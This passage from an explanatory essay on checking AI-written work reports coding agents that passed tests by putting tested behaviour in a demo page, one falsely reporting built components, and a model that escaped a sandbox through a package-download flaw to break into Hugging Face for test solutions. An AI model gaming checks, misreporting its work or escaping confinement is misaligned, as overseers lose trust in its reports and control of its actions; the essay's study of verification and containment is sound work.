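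The researchers had 222 tests that compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. The tests had to click on a table displayed on a page, so each agent also wrote a demonstration page for them to run on. Each agent did the job nine times, three times without access to the tests and six times with the ability to run them and see which ones failed, but not to read their code. The instructions always asked for reusable parts rather than a monolithic demo. In three of the six runs with tests, they also said that the tests were an aid and not the goal.

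| | No access to the tests (6 runs) | Access to the tests (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in eleven runs, 161 in the other |
| Runs with tested behaviour in the demo instead of the library | 0 | 7 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent never used the tests. GPT-5.5 produced five of the seven bad runs, and Claude produced the other two, both under the looser instructions. One of the seven had no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, yet the agent reported that it had implemented the components.

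To confirm that the libraries in these runs were useless, the researchers replaced parts of them with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run that had also passed all 29 tests, 12 failed after the replacement because the demo used the library.

This evidence comes from one task and two agents, and the researchers leave open how common the behaviour is. The tests were not faulty, since a correct library would have passed all of them, but they didn't check where the code was. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) found a related gap in six coding models, which consistently did better on the examples they could see than on more demanding checks.

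The customer could have prevented the problem by writing the demonstration page and denying the agent access to it. The tests would then have passed only if the library worked. The researchers did something like this to score the runs that had no tests, in which the agents had delivered libraries but no demo.

### Partial completion

Most jobs resemble the data table or the literature review more than the 256-bit adder. The sensible approach is to split them into a specified core, which a machine checks, and a remainder, which people judge. When the core passes, the job is partially complete, and calling it "complete" would encourage the agent to neglect the remainder, as it did with the library.

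It also helps to write down what the machine checks don't cover, with the name of the person who will judge it. For the literature review, that might be "a specialist confirms that the summaries of the ten most important papers are fair". This still requires judgement, but much less than "review the review", and it lets the specialist focus on the part that no machine has checked.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a way to make the remainder easier to supervise. When an agent has to judge something, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient, it also writes a file recording its reasons and the material it relied on. A program checks that the file exists and lists the material accurately. If any of that material changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. No program can check the reasons themselves, but another agent or a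 person can reread them, and Matsakis expects better agents to find mistakes that earlier ones missed. An agent could still write a plausible file for a poor decision.

Sometimes the checkable core of a task can grow. CRA's *Beyond Code* (2026), a report from the computing research community, recommends research on tools that ask users what they want before the work starts and reveal hidden assumptions. When someone can state an answer exactly, that part of the task moves from the remainder into the core.

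### Tasks that end and duties that don't

The task of building a database that satisfies a set of clauses has an end, but no proof can give an end to the task of keeping that database running, because the world keeps changing after the check. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until an update to a graphics driver leaves it with too little memory and it crashes. People also change their minds about what they want. A company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one.

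A standing duty can still be a source of jobs that end. An operator might write:

If more than 1 per cent of requests fail for five minutes, restore the previous version. If failures are still above 1 per cent ten minutes later, call an engineer and stop.

An agent that follows this has a definite end point, even if it hasn't solved the problem. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which monitors check the important requirements and assumptions, and people choose the response to each alert in advance. Whoever runs the service keeps the duty itself, including deciding whether 1 per cent is the right figure.

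### Will proof become routine?

De Moura expects proof to become an ordinary part of software that AI writes. He told Lorica that engineers would then spend more of their time on what software should do and on whether a specification captures it. Anthropic's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries support the view that cost is no longer the main obstacle, though De Moura and Anthropic both have products that benefit if this is right. Lowering that cost still takes work. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, continues to build conventional proof automation, partly because shorter proofs make better training data for AI.

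In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

These positions are compatible. De Moura is talking about software, where large parts of many jobs can be specified, and the chasm is between that kind of work and the rest. Better proof tools could even widen the chasm, because an automatic check also provides a score for training, as it did for the models that learned to write Dafny. The disagreement is about how much valuable work people can make checkable. The five examples suggest that they can do this for a good deal of programming and the clerical part of a literature review, but give little reason to expect the same for the judgement that makes a review valuable.

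### Specifying harm in the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes going much further. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. This is Zave and Jackson's argument from domain knowledge to requirements, where the requirement is that nobody comes to serious harm.

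Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises an objection much like Fetzer's, that a proof gives no strong guarantee about the physical world. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology that is far too complicated to model, and even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. For example, a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse every sequence on a list, but the proof would not show whether an unlisted sequence could start an epidemic, because that depends on human biology.

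Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model does not have to be exact if it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything that might happen and more. The system can also watch for observations that are impossible under the model, and switch to a safe mode if it sees any. Regulators already expect estimates of very small risks for aircraft and nuclear power stations, whose engineers do not have perfect models either.

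A simple inequality shows where the two sides differ:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Proof can reduce the first term to perhaps one in a billion, but if there is a one in a hundred chance that the model omits something important, the guaranteed limit on the risk of failure is still about one in a hundred. Trials can reduce the second term, but slowly. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. A railway can collect evidence on roughly that scale, but nobody can do so for epidemics.

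The replies are strongest for systems that resemble a railway, with surroundings that people built and a safe mode that is actually safe. seL4's developers used a conservative model, which assumed that programs might do anything at all. But a model that allows for too many possibilities rules out every useful action, and the system ends up like the door controller that never opens its doors. Stopping is also a poor safe mode for an AI system that runs a power grid. For harm in general, the critics have the stronger argument so far, because nobody has produced a world model that could support such a proof.

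### Bounding the result and bounding the work

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI need not be a single agent pursuing long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A proof checker fits this arrangement well, since it applies the same test to work from every service.

But the check limits only what people accept, not what the service does while working. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox. According to Krentsel and colleagues, it exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the test's reference solutions. The task was bounded and its answers could be checked, but a stolen solution would presumably have passed as easily as one the model had worked out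 itself.

The same paper reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations through a misconfigured test environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

Drexler's bounds on resources and time therefore need their own enforcement. Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that telling an agent not to use a system is weaker than removing its password or blocking the network. An agent's permissions are also access rules, so the three-clause specification for contractors could be adapted to them: the agent may read these files, may run these programs, and may do nothing else. A proof of those rules would assume that the software enforcing them has no vulnerabilities. The OpenAI model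 escaped through such a vulnerability in the one service that the sandbox let it use to download software packages.
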